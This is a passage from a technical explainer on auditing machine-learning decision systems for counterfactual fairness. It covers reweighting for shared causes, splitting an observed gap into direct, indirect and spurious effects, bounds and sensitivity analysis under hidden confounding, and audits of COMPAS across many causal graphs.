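At every correlation in the table, the applicant who scored 60 is more likely than not to be admitted in group 1, but whether this is true of the applicant who scored 52 depends on the correlation.

De Lara's framework has limits as a tool for fairness audits. It starts from a known causal graph and assumes no hidden shared causes. With several features, only pairings consistent with the graph are allowed. For race or sex at birth, even the group distributions in the first step rest on the argument that the attribute is exogenous, not on an experiment.

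An auditor who reports results for individuals should therefore disclose

- why the other group's members can serve as counterparts, including the evidence for exogeneity,
- how the pairing was made, with the features, units and distance, or the causal graph,
- how closely the counterparts match the other group, and how many decisions the method reverses when the correct number is zero, and
- whose results change under other plausible pairings.

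The applicant who scored 60 could then be told that they would have been admitted as a member of group 1 if people keep their rank, but that their chance of admission falls to about 81% if the correlation is 0.9.

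## Auditing when the sensitive attribute is not exogenous

When the sensitive attribute and the features share a cause, group 1's records no longer show what members of group 0 would have been like in group 1. If the data include every shared cause, the auditor can correct for them and still estimate a single figure. If some causes are hidden, or the auditor doesn't know which variables affect which, the auditor can at best give a range, whose width depends on the assumptions made.

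### Comparing people with the same background

In the neighbourhood example, a person's neighbourhood affects both their group and their chance of having taken advanced mathematics. In the file, 72% of group 1 and 38% of group 0 took the course. The auditor wants to know what share of group 0 would have taken it if they had been in group 1.

Suppose the file records neighbourhood. In group 1, 40% of people from neighbourhood 0 and 80% of people from neighbourhood 1 took the course. If group membership is as good as random among people from the same neighbourhood, these rates also apply to their neighbours in group 0. Since 80% of group 0 comes from neighbourhood 0 and 20% from neighbourhood 1, the counterfactual rate is

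0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48.

In general, if Z stands for the shared causes,

P(X(a') | A = a) = Σ P(X | A = a', Z = z) · P(Z = z | A = a),

where the sum runs over all values z. The features come from the other group, and the mix of backgrounds comes from the person's own group. Using the whole population's mix instead would give the interventional rate of 0.60.

Reweighting the records is easier when the audited model uses many features. Each member of group 1 from neighbourhood 0 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each one from neighbourhood 1 gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 members of group 1, 80 people from neighbourhood 0 and 640 from neighbourhood 1 took the course, so the weighted total is 80 × 4 + 640 × 0.25 = 480. The auditor can run the model on the weighted records and compare the results with the decisions group 0 received. Reweighting reduces precision because 200 people account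 for 80% of the weight. By a common approximation, the 1,000 weighted records are only about as informative as 308 unweighted ones.

The method needs three conditions:

1. Among people with the same Z, group membership is independent of the features they would have in each group. No hidden shared cause remains, and selection into the data hasn't created a link of its own.
2. The attribute doesn't affect Z.
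3. Every value of Z that occurs in group a also occurs in group a'.

The second condition fails in the version where landlords turn members of group 0 away from neighbourhood 1. Reweighting still gives 0.48 in that version, although the correct rate is 0.72.

The third condition fails completely in the university example with two regions. Everyone from the south belongs to group 0, so the data include no southerners in group 1 from whom to estimate how southern applicants would have scored in that group. Recording region doesn't help unless the auditor already knows how much northern schools add to scores. Partial failures are less serious. If a tenth of group 0 came from a neighbourhood with no members of group 1, the counterfactual rate for that tenth could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rate for group 0 as a whole could vary by 0.10. Adding shared causes to Z makes the first condition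 more plausible but the third harder to meet, because finer categories are more likely to be missing one group.

Under these conditions, a counterfactually fair predictor must also satisfy parity within each level of Z. If the university admits everyone who took the course and nobody else, its admission rate is 10 percentage points higher for group 1 than for group 0 in both neighbourhoods, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

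The auditor should look at the effect within each subgroup, such as each age group, before averaging. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup where women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to be hired among younger applicants and 20 points more likely among older ones. The two age groups are equally common, so the average effect of sex is zero. But more of the female applicants are young than old, so being male would have raised their average chance of being hired by 3.6 points.

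### Three parts of an observed gap

Plečko and Bareinboim build this kind of adjustment into a template called the standard fairness model. The model has four categories of variables, which are the sensitive attribute, the shared causes Z, the mediators W, which the attribute may affect, and the outcome. For the COMPAS risk score, they treat race as the attribute and put sex and age in Z and past offences and the current charge in W. The auditor doesn't need to model how the variables within Z or within W affect one another, but the basic version assumes that no hidden causes link the four categories.

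The template lets an auditor split an observed gap into three effects, which Zhang and Bareinboim defined in 2018. Write Ŷ(1, W(0)) for the decision people would get if the model treated them as members of group 1 but their mediators stayed as they would be in group 0. For a favourable decision, Ŷ = 1, the effects are:

- **Direct:** P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0)
- **Indirect:** P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)
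- **Spurious:** P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0)

The direct and indirect effects describe what would change for group 0 if its members were in group 1. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two sets of people if everyone were in group 1. Adding the three effects cancels the middle terms and leaves the observed gap.

If the university admits exactly those who took the course, the observed gap is 0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34. The direct effect is zero because the rule doesn't use group membership. The indirect effect, through the course, is 0.48 − 0.38 = 0.10. The spurious effect is 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24. Group membership therefore causes less than a third of the gap.

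When group membership is exogenous, the spurious effect is zero, because both sets of people would have the same distribution of features in group 1. This is the case in the version with the landlords, where neighbourhood becomes a mediator and group membership causes all 34 points.

The direct and indirect effects can also cancel. In the original university example, the cutoff on X − 8A is counterfactually fair and admits a third of group 0. If the university treated group 0 applicants as members of group 1 but left their scores unchanged, it would admit none of them, so the direct effect is −1/3. The 8 extra points they would have scored in group 1 raise the rate back to a third, so the indirect effect is 1/3. Barach's method changes the attribute but holds merit features fixed, so it measures only the direct effect, which is why it flagged this rule as unfair.

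### Whether the spurious part counts as unfair

Counterfactual fairness ignores the spurious effect. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that this effect lies causally before the attribute. Changing an applicant's group would not change the neighbourhood they came from, so it would not remove the disadvantage of having lived there.

The law is less clear-cut. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the spurious effect "legally admissible" and attributes this view to Plečko and Bareinboim. But Plečko and Bareinboim write that the US doctrine of disparate impact, which can apply to a neutral policy with unequal results, is also concerned with spurious effects. An employer may still be able to defend such a policy as a business necessity.

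Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, argue that whether a spurious effect is unfair depends on the outcome. A correlation between race and actual reoffending that runs through postcode may not be unfair. But an algorithm that assigns risk scores may have inferred postcode from its inputs and used it against African-American defendants, so they would count a spurious effect on the score as unfair, particularly when nobody knows all the variables on the spurious routes.

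This is a good reason to investigate a spurious effect, but not enough to call every score that has one unfair. The university's rule has a spurious effect of 24 points even though the university doesn't use it to infer where applicants live. Whether those points are unfair depends on whether students need the course to succeed. If they don't, the university is penalising people for their neighbourhood without a good reason, much as a lender does by rejecting applications based on postcode. The auditor should therefore report separately the 10 points that group membership caused and the 24 points that the university has to justify on other grounds.

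### Bounds when shared causes are hidden

If the file doesn't record neighbourhood and the auditor assumes nothing about it, the data don't limit the counterfactual rate. Anywhere from none to all of group 0 might have taken the course if they had belonged to group 1. In partial identification, the auditor uses causal assumptions to rule out some of these rates and reports the range that remains.

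Rho and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for categorical data:

1. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference finds the causal graphs that fit the correlations in the data, allowing for hidden shared causes.
2. The analyst discards graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects someone's age.
3. For each remaining graph, a program generates thousands of complete causal models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each.
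4. The analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The third step must account for hidden causes, which could take any form. But when every recorded variable has only a few possible values, hidden causes can make those variables respond to one another in only a finite number of ways. Rho and colleagues prove that a hidden variable with a limited number of values can therefore represent any hidden cause. For four linked yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. The program randomly assigns each person one of these values that fits their record, updates the equations and the frequency of each value, and repeats. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the 95% ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

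They then applied the method to COMPAS, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how each change would affect the chance of a high score, in percentage points.

| Change | Observed gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any other race to African-American | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | −20.2 | −23.5 to 0.1 | about −10 to 10 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
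| From female to male | 6.3 | 0 | −5.8 to 17.4 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The result for race follows almost entirely from the graph, which has no causal path from race to the score, either direct or through prior offences and the current charge. If the graph is right about this, changing a person's race would not have changed their score, so the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap of 25.4 points. The narrow range reflects only the sampling uncertainty in that gap.

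Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Their conclusion requires that race has no effect on a person's criminal record, but an example earlier in their paper suggests that racially biased judges could create such an effect. An auditor who finds that example plausible should reject the graph and the two zeros that depend on it.

Rho and colleagues estimate a negative direct effect of age, so that being older lowers the score, but the range just includes zero. Another of their estimates, the direct effect averaged over all defendants, suggests the opposite, with a range of −0.4 to 9.8 points. The evidence on age is therefore weak. For sex, both estimated ranges include zero.

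They also estimated effects for defendants with particular records, which is closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition. A woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would have been 7.9 to 47.4 percentage points more likely to get a high score as a man. A woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences would have been 2.0 to 40.8 percentage points less likely. We can infer the direction of each effect from these ranges, but little about its size.

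The 95% ranges are also narrower than true worst-case bounds. When the data can't distinguish between two causal models, the program's starting assumptions determine how often it generates each, and more data won't change this. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest results instead. An auditor who needs a guarantee should use this wider range.

### Varying the strength of a hidden cause

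Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a given conclusion. The auditor assumes a weak hidden cause, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion changes. People who know the subject then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

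Kilbertus and colleagues were early to apply it to counterfactual fairness. In their law-school model, the noise terms for college grades and exam scores can be correlated with each other, up to a chosen maximum, but not with race. Like the earlier example where poor health lowered two marks, the model keeps exogeneity but drops the assumption that all noise terms are independent.

They first built a predictor that would be fair if the noise terms were independent. They then refitted the equations with a given correlation between those terms, used the refitted equations to simulate changing each student's race, and measured how much the prediction changed. With linear equations, the prediction would not change. Take the earlier model of a test score, X₁ = 60 + 8A + U₁, and a school grade, X₂ = 0.5X₁ + 2A + U₂. If U₁ and U₂ are correlated, an auditor who ignores this might estimate 0.7 instead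 of 0.5 for the effect of the score on the grade. The same regression would then estimate 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4 for the direct effect of group membership. Moving a student to group 1 would still add 0.7 × 8 + 0.4 = 6 to the grade, the same as the true effect of 0.5 × 8 + 2.

Kilbertus and colleagues allowed curved relationships, where such errors need not cancel. In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as the correlation rose from 0 to about 0.1, increased only gradually up to about 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that a poor fit caused the initial jump and that numerical problems caused the last rise. A survey of British health service staff, with three correlated noise terms, showed a similar pattern. In both datasets the fair predictor stayed fairer than two ordinary regressions. That comparison is loose, because for the regressions they measured the distance from the fair predictor's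 output, not the change when a person's race changes.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) addresses the case where exogeneity fails. It allows hidden causes that link the attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the recorded shared causes, so the attribute's noise can be correlated with the noise of any of these. It doesn't include hidden causes that link only the mediators and the outcome, so its method and that of Kilbertus and colleagues cover largely different cases. Its method bounds the direct, indirect and spurious effects for groups, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues measured changes in individual predictions.

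A number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1, limits the strength of the hidden causes. With two groups, among people with the same recorded background, no value of a hidden cause can be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

A simplified version works for the neighbourhood example when the file doesn't record neighbourhood. It divides people into those who would take the course as members of group 1 and those who wouldn't. In group 1, these shares are 72% and 28%. If neither share can differ between the groups by more than a factor of 2, then between 14% and 56% of group 0 would not take the course as members of group 1, so between 44% and 86% would. Subtracting group 0's actual rate of 38% gives an effect of group membership between 6 and 48 percentage points.

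| Γ | Counterfactual rate for group 0 | Effect of group membership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 34 points |
| 1.5 | 58% to 81% | 20 to 43 points |
| 2 | 44% to 86% | 6 to 48 points |
| 3 | 24% to 91% | −14 to 53 points |

The conclusion that membership of group 0 lowers people's chances holds until Γ reaches about 2.2. The true rate is 48%, which lies outside the range for Γ = 1.5. In group 0, 52% of people would not take the course if they were members of group 1. That is 1.86 times the share of group 1 who don't take it, so the range for any Γ below 1.86 excludes the true rate. The auditor can't estimate Γ from the file. As a rough guide, the auditor can check how much the groups differ in the causes the file records and ask whether a hidden cause could plausibly differ more.

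Schröder and colleagues found the same in simulations, where their bounds contained the true effects only if Γ was large enough. They also used the bounds to train models. The direct effect could be 6 to 14 points for an ordinary model, 5 to 6 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes, and 0 to 1 for a robust model, which was trained to keep the worst case small. They then predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of US prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so the result shows how the method changes predictions but can't confirm that it removed the right amount of the difference.

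Realistic assumptions can make the ranges too wide to use. Fawkes and colleagues found this in *The Fragility of Fairness* for group measures such as demographic parity when they allowed for plausible errors and biases in the data.

The method also requires the rest of the causal graph to be right. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants and built in direct discrimination by sex. They found that 43% of decisions would change if sex changed along routes the lender has declared unacceptable. This share stayed above about 21% when they added a hidden cause at the highest strength they tried, but they don't specify which variables that cause affects, so it is hard to say what the test rules out. Leaving the arrow from sex to the credit decision out of the graph hid almost all the discrimination,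 reducing the measured share to 1.2%.

### Auditing over many causal graphs

Valério and colleagues audit a model against a set of graphs instead of just one. The auditor states only what they are confident about, for example that prior convictions can't affect race. A search algorithm then looks for graphs that fit the data and obey these restrictions. It repeats the search on many resamples of the data and keeps every graph that fits equally well. For each graph, the auditor fits equations, calculates everyone's counterfactual, and counts how many decisions change. The result is an average reversal rate with a range across the graphs.

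The COMPAS experiment used three models trained to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, without race as an input. The search was restricted to causal graphs in which race, age and sex come before all other variables in the causal order and have no arrows among them. It produced 352 graphs. The first column of results shows the share of white defendants predicted not to reoffend whose prediction would reverse if they were black. The second shows the share of black defendants predicted to reoffend whose prediction would reverse if they were white.

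| Model | White to black | Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |

These ranges are at most 5 points wide, and the range for gradient boosting has no visible width. But the ranges cover only disagreement among the graphs, not the chance that the 1,230 defendants in the test set were unrepresentative. The method also assumes no hidden variables and no selection bias.

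Restrictions can also produce narrow ranges that contradict each other. In a simulation with one attribute and two features, the average reversal rate for a logistic regression was 20.5% with no restrictions, with a range of 0 to 60%. Requiring the attribute to come first raised the rate to 57.9%, with a range of 50.0% to 66.7%. Ruling out an arrow from the attribute to one of the features lowered it to 0.4%, with a range of 0 to 6.7%. The last two ranges can't both be right, so an auditor should run the audit under each set of restrictions that informed people might defend.

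On the Adult income data, the method found little sign of discrimination without restrictions, but when restrictions were added it found with high confidence that women were treated unfairly. That confidence is misplaced if sex is exogenous in the population, because Adult's selection rules then mean that no model in which sex is exogenous has the right counterfactuals. Adding more graphs of the same kind can't fix this.

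Robertson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.5 million simulated causal models to predict what outcomes would have been without the sensitive attribute's influence. The network can make these predictions for a new dataset without being given a causal graph. But the attribute was exogenous in every simulation, so the predictions can't be relied on when a real attribute isn't.

Allowing for hidden causes can change an audit's result more than switching between graphs that have none. On the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues found that changing a defendant's race would reverse more than a quarter of the predictions they examined, while Rho and colleagues found that it would not change the score at all. The studies audited different predictors, but they also explain the link between race and prior convictions differently. Valério and colleagues rule out hidden causes, so any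 link must be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allow hidden causes, which account for the whole link in the graph they chose. An auditor could combine the approaches by running the Bayesian method on several graphs, including some in which race affects convictions. Rho and colleagues designed their method to allow this, although they used only one graph for each attribute. They expect the ranges to widen as more graphs are added.
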